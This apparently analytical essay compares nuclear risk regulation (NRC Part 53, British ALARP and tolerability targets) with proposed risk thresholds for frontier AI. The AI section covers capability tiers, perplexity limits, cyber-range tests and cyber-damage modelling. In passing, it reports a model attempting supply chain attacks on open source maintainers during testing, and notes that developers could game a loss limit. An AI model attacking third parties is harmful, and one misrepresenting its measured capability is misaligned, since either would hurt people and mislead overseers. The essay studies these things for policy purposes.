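Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute argued that the NRC should use a measure of overall risk to decide whether a plant is safe enough. Such a measure already reflects the effect of every other requirement, he reasoned, so it was "counterintuitive and incongruent" to say that a plant could meet an appropriate objective for overall risk without having shown adequate protection. He also thought it arbitrary to let each applicant propose its own standard, since the NRC could then hold similar plants to different standards.

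The institute did not hold to the first argument consistently. With the Nuclear Innovation Alliance and a stakeholder group that Stein also represented, it recommended renaming the measure a "comprehensive safety metric" and not using it as the sole basis for decisions. White, who wrote the alliance's comments, wanted to keep the measure in the rule as one of several requirements and to let applicants use qualitative evaluations as well.

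The NRC answered that "no single regulatory requirement governs whether a plant is 'safe enough'". This states the agency's policy but does not refute Stein's reasoning. A better answer is that the other requirements partly protect against accidents missing from the calculated total, which matters most for new designs. Another commenter, Tom Gurdziel, wanted a small expert panel to review each new type of reactor until it had run for five to seven years. The NRC replied that discussions before an application and inspections afterward could largely meet his concern.

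Stein's complaint about unequal standards is harder to dismiss. One developer might adopt the QHOs while another proposes a limit on the dose from the worst credible accident, and the rule gives no common scale for comparing them. He also doubted that a company could develop a new metric and win approval for it within a single application, since the NRC had needed years and several layers of review for its own. He expected most applicants to use the QHOs instead. The NRC disagreed and said it planned to issue Regulatory Guide 1.263 on how to develop and submit other metrics. After the final rule came out, the Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* called it a "hybrid" that still had no clear definition of "safe enough".

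The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted the measure to have less authority. It proposed an integrated safety assessment that would consider the plant's equipment and programs, provide defense in depth, and "evaluate residual risk". That wording would have required an applicant to examine the remaining risk but not to meet any particular objective. The institute also suggested moving the metric into guidance, because different designs need different measures. For example, several microreactor developers expect no credible accident to expose anyone offsite to more than 100 rem, the dose at which the NRC's 2007 feasibility study began counting prompt deaths. A prompt-death metric would therefore give the NRC little information about such a plant.

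The NRC rejected both changes. The proposed wording said that the assessment would "assure adequate protection", and the agency did not want to equate one criterion with the legal standard. It also thought that moving the metric into guidance would remove a foundation of the rule and make licensing less predictable. The variety of designs is a good reason for flexibility, but Part 53 already lets applicants choose a suitable metric, so that variety is a weak reason to have no requirement.

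Kairos Power, a reactor developer, proposed a simpler exception, under which designs would not need the QHOs if their accidents would cause a dose of less than 1 rem at the site boundary. The NRC replied that no applicant has to use them. A limit on dose alone does not account for how often people receive that dose. Under the EPA's cancer coefficient, a 1 rem accident that happened more than about once in 290 years would by itself put the risk to a person at the boundary above the cancer objective's figure.

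Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the requirement was too subjective and would complicate the NRC's aim of making new reactors about as safe as existing ones. The agency answered that the rule was clear enough to achieve that aim.

Lyman's objection is persuasive where an applicant chooses the QHOs, because existing plants generally do much better than those objectives require. A new plant that barely met the prompt-death objective would pose more than 30 times the risk calculated for Surry from internal causes. A new plant might still be as safe as Surry, but only because of the other requirements. The NRC could also reject an objective as too lax, although it would have trouble rejecting one it has already called acceptable.

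### The wider revision under Executive Order 14300

The NRC proposed Part 53 seven months before Executive Order 14300, but later announced it as a rulemaking under that order (NRC, 2026). The order, issued in May 2025, told the agency to revise its regulations and adopt data-backed thresholds. But the final rule sets no threshold for total risk, and on that point it provides less numerical certainty than the staff's 2023 draft would have.

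Other parts of the program could shift the balance more. The licensing overhaul that the NRC proposed in July 2026 would bring its older licensing rules into line with Part 53. According to POWER Magazine, the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, said it would "strip out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" and signaled that he wanted to finish it quickly. Conservative assumptions can be wasteful, but they also compensate for errors and omissions in a risk assessment. If the NRC removes them because the calculated risk is low, safety depends more on that calculation being right. The proposal would keep "reasonable assurance" as the basis for safety findings, so officials could still refuse a design even if its calculated risk was low.

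The NRC was also developing a separate rule to speed up the licensing of microreactors and other reactors whose accidents would have small consequences. A lighter review makes sense if the consequences are small, but the NRC has to establish that they are before it can decide how much review a design needs.

NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), a final rule that took effect on May 15, gives the agency more freedom in how it conducts the hearings that the law requires for some licenses. The rule does not change the safety criteria.

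The executive order also told the NRC to cut the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards back to the work the law requires, and to focus the committee's licensing reviews on novel or noteworthy issues. Yet the NRC relied on the committee when it defended Part 53 in March 2026. Herschel Specter of Micro-Utilities had asked for a special group of experts to look for unforeseen accidents that could quickly breach a containment. The NRC said this was outside the rule's scope, but noted that the committee would review new reactor applications and might point out "overlooked event sequences".

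The first reactor of an unusual type should still qualify as novel and get the committee's attention. Later versions are the greater risk, because they may look routine even though the design has little operating history. An accident left out of the first risk assessment could then be left out of all the others, and fewer outside experts would be looking for it.

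## British numerical targets beside the duty to reduce risk

Applicants under Part 53 propose their own objective for total risk. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses nuclear sites, publishes numerical targets for its inspectors to use at every plant. But an operator whose plant meets all of these targets can still be breaking the law if it has passed up a cheap way to make the plant safer.

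### Reasonably practicable

The duty comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires all employers in Great Britain to protect workers and the public from risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Safety specialists usually describe this as reducing risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). ONR calls such duties goal-based because they usually leave the operator free to choose how to comply. A nuclear operator also needs a site license, which requires it to produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the plant is safe.

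The usual reading of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. The trade magazine SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* notes that the case was a civil injury claim and predates the Act. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), the law then required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every underground travel route. An owner who failed to do so was liable unless the owner proved that preventing the failure had not been reasonably practicable.

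The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the general workplace safety regulator, still quotes the court's test in *ALARP "at a glance"*. The owner weighs the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may leave out a precaution only if there is "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice.

The word "gross" favors safety. A measure that costs £3 million and brings £2 million in benefits fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but a British operator might still have to adopt it. Under HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which covers major industrial hazards, the operator must also subtract its own savings, such as lower replacement costs, from the measure's cost before comparing that cost with the benefits.

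Judges have not always required the disproportion to be gross. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, a report to the prime minister (Fingleton, 2025), cites a judgment in which the test was only whether precautions are "disproportionate to the risk involved". In *Baker v Quantum* (2011), Lord Mance of the Supreme Court called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on statutory wording that requires an employer only to do all that is reasonably practicable. Some lawyers consider his remark binding and others do not, so operators can't be sure how much weight the law gives to safety.

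### Three regions of risk

The *Edwards* test compares a risk with the cost of reducing it, but sets no level that is too high at any price. In 1987 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk from nuclear power stations. HSE's answer, the "tolerability of risk" framework, dates from 1988, and in 2001 HSE extended it to all industries. It divides risk into three regions:

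- **Unacceptable.** The yearly risk of death is above 1 in 1,000 for a worker or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. Regulators would rule out the activity unless there were exceptional reasons to allow it.
- **Tolerable.** People put up with the risk because of the activity's benefits, provided that the operator has reduced it to ALARP.
- **Broadly acceptable.** The yearly risk is below 1 in a million. Regulators do not press for further reductions, but the operator's legal duty continues.

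ALARP is law, while the three regions are only regulators' policy.

### The paired numbers

ONR converts the regions into nine numerical targets in its main guidance for inspectors, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014). Each target has a Basic Safety Level (BSL), at the border of the unacceptable region, and a Basic Safety Objective (BSO), where the broadly acceptable region begins. The table gives the main figures for accidents from ONR's draft revision of the principles (2026). Ten millisieverts (mSv) equal one rem.

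| Frequency or risk per year | BSL | BSO |
|---|---|---|
| An individual's risk of death from accidents | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Accidents giving a person off site 0.1 to 1 mSv | 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 to 10 mSv | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 to 100 mSv | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 to 1,000 mSv | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| More than 1,000 mSv | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Accidents killing 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

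The target for each dose band limits the total frequency of all accidents in that band at a facility, so an operator can't meet it by splitting one hazard into many small accident sequences. Inspectors also compare an individual's combined risk from all the facilities on a site with a target, whereas the American objectives apply to each reactor.

The limit in the bottom row originated in a 1990 report on the proposed Hinkley Point C reactor. It covers immediate and eventual deaths, on and off the site, with no cut-off at 10 or 50 miles. If radiation causes fatal cancer at the commonly assumed rate of 5% per 1,000 mSv, a release would cause 100 deaths at a collective dose of about 200,000 person-rem. The NRC has no such limit on total harm. The British limit is crude, though, because it treats an accident that kills 100 people the same as one that kills 10,000.

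It also leaves out contaminated land, but another principle in the 2026 draft partly covers this. Under it, designers should show that they have "practically eliminated" large or early releases, which means making them either physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely. ONR defines a large release as one that would require off-site protective measures with no limit in time or area. This definition covers the lasting loss of a town even if everyone evacuates safely, unlike the definitions based on early deaths that the NRC staff tried and dropped.

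### What each level triggers

ONR expects a new plant to meet every BSL. An older plant may exceed one because its designers worked to earlier standards or because equipment has deteriorated. If the BSL is also a legal limit, as two of the dose limits for normal operation are, the operator must restore compliance. For other BSLs, inspectors assume that further improvements are very likely to be reasonably practicable and press the operator to look for them, through new research if necessary. The plant may keep running only if nothing more is reasonably practicable in the short term. Inspectors should want a plan for reducing the risk later, and should also consider shutting the plant down.

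Below the BSO, inspectors stop asking for improvements and check only whether the operator's arguments are valid, because ONR considers that its staff can do more good where risks are higher. The operator "is not given the option of stopping at this level", because the law requires it to make any further improvement that is reasonably practicable. The operator may also be justified in stopping before it reaches the BSO, if the remaining improvements cost too much. EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* for the EPR, a large reactor design, therefore treats meeting the BSOs as one element of the ALARP case.

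Inspectors start with "relevant good practice", the established standards and methods for controlling a hazard, rather than the numerical targets. ONR has found that risks are usually at least tolerable at plants that follow good practice. An operator may support its case with a cost-benefit analysis but may not use one to justify falling short of good practice. ONR also warns inspectors against arguing over small refinements that would bring a risk estimate just inside a target, since these do not make an unsafe plant safe. Where a plant only just meets a target, inspectors should take a pessimistic view of the estimate.

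The 2026 draft also says that an operator should not justify a short period of high risk solely by its duration, or by averaging the risk over a longer time, and that inspectors should be wary if the operator keeps extending the period. Under this guidance, a risk estimate scaled down to seven weeks could not by itself have justified keeping Davis-Besse running.

### Three improvements at one plant

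Suppose that an invented plant has one significant accident, a leak expected once in 20,000 years. It would give 5,000 neighbors an average of 20 mSv each, and the most exposed neighbor 50 mSv. The leak would eventually kill:

5,000 × 20 mSv × 5% per 1,000 mSv = 5 people

The plant meets every objective in the table. Accidents in the 10 to 100 mSv band happen half as often as the BSO allows, and the most exposed neighbor's risk of death is about 1 in 8 million per year. Over 40 years, the expected number of deaths is:

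40 × 1 in 20,000 × 5 = 0.01

If society values preventing a death at £2 million, an assumed figure, preventing the leak is worth £20,000 before discounting. The operator has three ways to do it:

| Improvement | Cost | Cost ÷ benefit | Required at a factor of 1? | Required at a factor of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | £5,000 | 0.25 | yes | yes |
| Backup valve | £60,000 | 3 | no | yes |
| Filter building | £3 million | 150 | no | no |

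The operator must install the alarm or something equally effective, even though no inspector would ask for it. It does not have to construct the filter building, because by any reasonable standard the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

If the alarm were impossible, the decision on the valve would depend on how far its cost must exceed its benefit before the law lets the operator leave it out. ONR says only that the disproportion should be greater where the risk is higher. Fingleton reports that in practice people use a factor of 10 at the BSL and 1 at the BSO. This plant is below the BSO, so its operator could leave the valve out, but the operator of a plant near the BSL would have to fit a valve with the same ratio of cost to benefit. If similar plants all had the valve as good practice, this operator could not use the calculation to justify leaving it out.

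### The American structure compared

The NRC could not normally compel an American owner to install the alarm, because averting a hundredth of a death in 40 years is not the substantial increase in safety that the Backfit Rule requires. In Britain the operator must show why it has not done more. The difference matters most for cheap measures that only the operator knows about, because the regulator can't propose them.

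It is unclear how much the British duty to reduce risk achieves once risk is below the Basic Safety Objective (BSO). Inspectors no longer ask for further reductions at that level, so the operator mostly enforces the duty on itself. The duty might matter mainly after an accident, when a court could ask why the operator had not installed a £5,000 alarm.

British officials also favor safety when they compare costs with benefits, while the NRC looks for a positive net benefit. The British approach multiplies the benefit by a factor above 1, so a precaution can be required even when it costs more than its benefit is worth. This makes sense as protection against errors in the risk estimate, and because the people at risk are usually not the ones who save money when the operator leaves a precaution out. It is harder to defend if the operator could have prevented more deaths by spending the same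 money elsewhere.

In 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed similar pairs of upper limits and goals, together with a duty to keep reducing risk. The Commission kept only the goals, which are close to the British objectives. The American figures for prompt death and fatal cancer add up to 2.5 in a million per year, while the BSO for death from an accident is 1 in a million per year. The comparison is rough because the American figures apply to an average neighbor and the cancer figure also covers routine emissions. The BSL for accidents is 100 in a million per year, and the NRC has no counterpart to it because adequate protection has no numerical definition. The BSL for accidents is not a legal limit, so neither country has a binding numerical limit on the risk of death from a reactor accident.

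A continuing duty also has no clear end, so it is hard for a company to know when it has done enough. Americans have made the same complaint about the NRC's "as low as reasonably achievable" rule for radiation doses. In *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026), Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, says the rule was "a fair idea" but in practice forced companies into ever stricter measures.

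### The Taskforce's criticism

In February 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, later choosing John Fingleton, an economist and former head of the Office of Fair Trading, to lead it. In its final report that November, the taskforce called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and made 47 recommendations. On ALARP, Fingleton argued that operators and regulators had come to focus on "as low as" and neglect "reasonably practicable".

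His main example is the BSO for the dose that a plant in normal operation gives a person off site. It follows from the broadly acceptable risk and the linear no-threshold model:

1 in a million ÷ 5% per 1,000 mSv = 0.02 mSv per year

The legal limit is 1 mSv a year. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, almost all from natural sources and medical procedures, and a transatlantic flight adds 0.08 mSv. Fingleton concluded that the objective was far too strict. His comparison shows that the dose is tiny, but it doesn't justify letting a company impose a risk above 1 in a million. Anyone who wants a higher objective has to accept a greater risk, reject the linear model, or set it another way.

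Fingleton's stronger argument rests on the finding that both operators and inspectors treat the BSOs as targets to reach. In theory, as defenders of the system say, a BSO only marks where inspectors stop asking for further improvements, but ONR also describes the BSOs as benchmarks of "modern safety standards and expectations". Good practice has become a target in a similar way, and each new design can raise the standard for the next, whether or not the risk has grown.

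Two of the report's cases come from the review of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. In one, some inspectors objected to how high the design would lift spent fuel, citing a 30-centimeter limit at Sizewell B, a different kind of reactor. One alternative would have needed a ramp structure 230 meters long. ONR accepted the original design after much time and expense. In the other, the designers added expensive air filters that cut the dose from emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. Under the linear model, that lowers a person's risk of fatal cancer by 5 in a billion per year.

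Fingleton placed some of the blame on operators, who often find it easier to add a safeguard than to argue against it. The Atomic Weapons Establishment saved about £94 million by arguing its case on earthquake protection at a new facility. He also found that most ALARP cases rely on qualitative arguments, and wanted operators to use cost-benefit analysis more.

He recommended that the government itself define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector and direct regulators to treat risks at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP unless there were "strong and compelling reasons to the contrary". The operator in the example could then presumably leave out the alarm, although it is worth four times its cost. This would bring Britain closer to the American system, in which the regulator can stop requiring improvements once a plant is safe enough.

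Another recommendation would replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate, based on factors including the likelihood and scale of harm, the cost, and whether a measure might prevent "a desirable activity". According to Nail (2025), the law firm Burges Salmon had proposed essentially the same test in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*.

### Replies and changes by late 2026

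In response to the review, ONR's chief executive, Mike Finnerty, promised more flexible assessments of new designs while staying "unwavering on safety", according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). ONR also issued a policy explaining that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept, not a legal requirement. ONR says the policy does not lower safety standards.

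Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex were much more critical. In a policy brief excerpted in nuclear-news' *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), they argue that the government bases its program on assumption instead of evidence, downplays safety risks and denies that there are trade-offs. They suspect that the cost of sustaining Britain's nuclear submarine industry is part of the motive. Their complaint about evidence is partly justified, because Fingleton's report does not cite the supporting material for its case studies, so outsiders would find them hard to check. But filters that avert almost no harm would be a waste even if nuclear power were a poor choice for Britain.

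The government accepted all 47 recommendations and set out its plans in *Building our nuclear nation* in March 2026. An expert panel would report by June on how the nuclear sector should apply the tolerability framework. Ministers planned to define gross disproportion in legislation by the end of the year, after consulting on how to keep the same level of protection. They also planned to let ONR consider economic growth, climate and national security.

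The government agreed with Fingleton that 0.02 mSv was too cautious, but it ruled out revising the linear model, the legal dose limits or the framework's numerical boundaries. With those unchanged, the calculation still gives 0.02 mSv, so the panel could justify a higher objective only by no longer tying it to the 1 in a million risk. The panel could do this because its terms included considering whether the framework was a suitable basis for numerical targets.

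ONR opened its draft principles to comment from July 27 to September 18, with the final version due in December, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). The draft renames the targets "risk indicators" and the BSO the "regulatory focus level", which it says is not a target or objective. It tells inspectors more firmly not to seek improvements when risk is below that level, provided the risk estimate is credible. The quality of the estimate therefore matters more, because inspectors could stop questioning too early if it omits an accident. The draft keeps the duty to reduce risk to ALARP at every plant.

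Wangmo (2026) reports in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that at the end of September the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. The clarification of how to define risk was more than 90 days overdue, so ONR had to consult on its new principles without it. According to Bradstock (2026), in *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027*, the government still aimed in November to finish the whole program by the end of 2027.

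## Numerical risk limits and substitute measures for frontier AI

American and British nuclear regulators have figures for how low a plant's risk of killing someone should be, and simpler measures that help them judge whether a plant meets those figures. Frontier AI has many simpler measures, such as scores on hacking tests, but no agreed figure for the harm those measures are supposed to limit.

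### Proposed limits on harm

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguished two ways to define when an AI system is too dangerous. A capability threshold specifies something the system can do, such as carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. In the paper's example, which used placeholders instead of numbers, a company might decide that its system must not raise the chance of criminals causing X dollars of damage by more than Y percentage points.

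"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" (2024) describes risk thresholds as more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. It advises companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. If risk estimates improved, risk thresholds could inform decisions more directly. The paper also says that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to choose the numbers. The NRC had reached a similar arrangement, keeping the quantitative health objectives (QHOs) in the background and using core damage frequency (CDF) and large early release frequency (LERF) day to day. But AI companies did not seem to use risk thresholds in 2024, so they had no figure from which to derive the capability thresholds they were already using.

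More recent proposals still do not specify the limits. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) want policymakers to set limits on expected harm, which they consider a more concrete basis for agreement than capabilities. They do not suggest a limit. In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, but left society to decide what the limits should be.

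The NRC's own method shows how hard it is to choose a number. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If the figure is $500 billion, the 0.1% ratio behind the QHOs would allow AI to add:

$500 billion × 0.001 = $500 million per year

Someone would have to decide whether the $500 million annual limit covers one model or all of them, since ten models at the limit would add $5 billion. Reactors do not cause the car crashes counted in their background risk, but criminals already use AI, so the AI limit would grow partly because of the harm it is meant to restrict. An average of $500 million a year could also mean either steady small losses or a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of losing $500 billion, which few people would consider equally acceptable. A loss of human control over AI has no background rate, so a 0.1% limit cannot be calculated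 for it.

### Capability thresholds and risk tiers

In practice, companies use capability thresholds. OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, a safety policy first published in December 2023. The framework's highest level for hacking is "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

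In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which was still in development. It isolated the test environments more strictly, paused internal work that did not yet meet the new security requirements, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical threshold. Reaching the threshold therefore called for more safeguards but did not prevent a release.

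OpenAI acted because it could not rule out the danger, whereas the NRC staff at Davis-Besse, by the inspector general's account, had waited for proof of it. OpenAI's approach is more cautious, but the company assesses its own product, and words such as "many" and "well-protected" leave a lot of room for judgment.

A capability threshold is also a different kind of surrogate from CDF. CDF accounts for the pumps and operators that prevent an accident, so a better pump lowers it. A model's capability stays the same when its developer adds a filter that blocks requests for hacking help. In this respect capability resembles the amount of radioactive material in a core, which limits how bad an accident could be but does not indicate how likely one is. Murray and colleagues make the related criticism that a company measuring only capability can't tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk or whether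 they are sufficient.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 code that companies can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, has a similar structure. For each major risk, such as cyberattacks, a company that signs the code must define measurable tiers based on capabilities, and may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than its model has reached. The code also calls for an estimate of the probability and severity of harm, which the company may give in words. The company chooses where each tier begins, much as an applicant under Part 53 proposes its own risk objective.

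### Perplexity as a yardstick

Capability thresholds depend on tests that new models keep outgrowing. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that has no such ceiling in sight. Companies train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it practices tasks such as coding and gets rewards for good results. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text after the first stage:

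loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity is better.

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures and suggested that laboratories adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not propose a value for the first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules.

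Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

The clearest limitation of loss as a measure is that it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table combines figures from *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (the Chinese news site 凤凰网, 2026) and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). The score is a composite measure of the finished model's abilities.

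| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | about the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | about the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

Kaplan also objected that a company could easily evade the limit by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as strong. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

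Comparing companies' perplexity scores is also difficult. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that scores depend on the test data and on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models each give a phrase a probability of 1 in 10,000. If one splits the phrase into two tokens and the other splits it into four, their perplexities on it are 100 (the square root of 10,000) and 10 (the fourth root). Measuring loss per character would remove this difference, but the companies would still need to agree on a text that none of their models had seen in training.

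Better perplexity does not always mean more correct answers, either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident model can have better perplexity while being less accurate. For example, on a test where each question has two possible answers, a cautious model might give the right answer a probability of 60% every time. It would always pick correctly and have a perplexity of 1.67. A more confident model might give the right answer a probability of 99% on nine out of ten questions and 40% on the other. It would get a tenth of the questions wrong but have a better perplexity of 1.11.

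Perplexity meets some of the criteria that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards set for a lower-level objective, since it is simple and laboratories already calculate it. But its consistency with the higher-level objective is poor, as o3 and GPT-4.5 show. The larger problem is that nobody has quantified that higher-level objective. The NRC staff could derive a benchmark for large early release frequency (LERF) because they had an objective for prompt death and an estimate of how many neighbors a release would kill. There is no equivalent of either for a perplexity limit, so whoever chose the limit would be setting the policy on acceptable risk rather than applying an existing one.

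The two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests. Pachocki wanted other measurements alongside loss. Kaplan would keep loss and also track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Using several measures makes sense for the same reason that the NRC uses both CDF and LERF: a model that stays under one limit may exceed another. Loss could still be useful within one company as a warning that the next model will be much stronger. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved sharply up to GPT-6.2.

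### What the December 2026 cyber-range test measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which represents a small, weakly defended company. AISI recorded three successes in ten attempts.

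AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a much harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11 runs before an unrelated fault stopped its last one, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

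GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network has been measured very well. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, which would have had only a 5% chance of happening if its true success rate were 78%, so the true rate is probably higher. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, so more runs would be cheap. Regulators can't check a reactor's PRA with repeated trials like these, because they would have to cause core meltdowns.

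But the result applies to one network under specific conditions. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI also says its ranges start after the attacker has some access to the network, so they do not test how the attacker gets in.

Other tests of the same generation of models gave less uniform results. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested the model on real software and hardware. It succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "Elite" ones. It did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels do not rank difficulty well for this model. An official would form a different impression of GPT-6 Astra from the AISI result alone than from Irregular's alone.

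An invented calculation shows how far a range result is from an estimate of harm. Suppose that the model succeeds 90% of the time once it is inside an unwatched network. For a criminal's attempt on a real company to work, the criminal must also get around the model's safeguards (1 chance in 10), gain a first foothold (1 in 20) and go unnoticed by defenders (1 in 5):

0.9 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0009, or about 1 in 1,100

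Moving the range result from 78% to 100% would change the estimate by less than a third. If analysts knew only that the chance of going unnoticed was between 1 in 50 and 1 in 2, the estimate could vary by a factor of 25, and running the range another hundred times would barely narrow it. To estimate yearly damage, analysts would also need to know how many criminals try, how often, and how much each success costs the victim.

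Some decisions don't need that estimate. After the test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organizations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The jump from no successes to 12 out of 12 is reason enough to improve defenses, but it can't establish whether a safeguard reduces the risk to an acceptable level.

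### Turning test scores into expected damage

Murray and colleagues, several of them at the research organization SaferAI, tried to calculate the missing steps. Their method, which a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes in full, borrows from PRA. They chose nine kinds of cyberattack and divided each into steps, much as an event tree divides a reactor accident. The result for each kind is the expected economic damage per year:

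damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They estimated these four factors for a world with little or no AI, using threat reports and past cases. They then asked how each factor would change if criminals had a model with given scores on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. A computer drew thousands of values from the resulting ranges to produce a distribution of total damage.

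In a hypothetical case, 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $2 million in damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 150, attempts per group to 20, the success rate to 2% and the damage per success to $3 million, the expected total rises ninefold to $180 million, though no single factor more than doubles. An evaluator who looked only at the success rate would see expected damage rise to $40 million, which is one-eighth of the actual increase.

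Errors multiply in the same way. If each input could be off by a factor of three in either direction and the errors are independent, the total could be off by about a factor of nine. If the experts are too optimistic about every input, the total could be off by a factor of 81.

For one of the nine models, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between. They differed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. Their estimates also diverged more as the benchmark tasks became harder, so they agreed least about the most capable AI. Under the NRC's rule of using means, one very high estimate could dominate the result.

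For the other models, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts. The simulated experts roughly matched the human ones on probabilities but generally expected smaller increases in quantities and less total damage. They were also less uncertain, especially about highly capable AI. Their lower uncertainty is not reassuring, because simulated experts built from similar training data may agree because they share the same mistakes.

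The models estimated that AI available at the time increased the expected damage in seven of the nine cases, and that AI able to solve every benchmark task would increase it further. The increases came from both more attacks and more effective ones. Human specialists reviewed the starting figures, and one checked the simulated experts' answers for implausible values. But these checks compare one set of opinions with another, and nobody has yet shown that the models predict actual losses. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

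Once a model solves every task in a benchmark, its score can't rise, so the calculation gives the same damage for that model and for a much stronger successor.

The project also tries to estimate how often people will attack, which the Commission declined to do in 1986 when it left sabotage out of the safety goals. Unlike reactor sabotage, cybercrime is at least common enough to leave a record.

### Which links have data

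For cyberattacks, the evidence becomes weaker with each step from the model toward the harm.

| Link | Basis |
|---|---|
| A model breaks into a simulated network | repeated runs |
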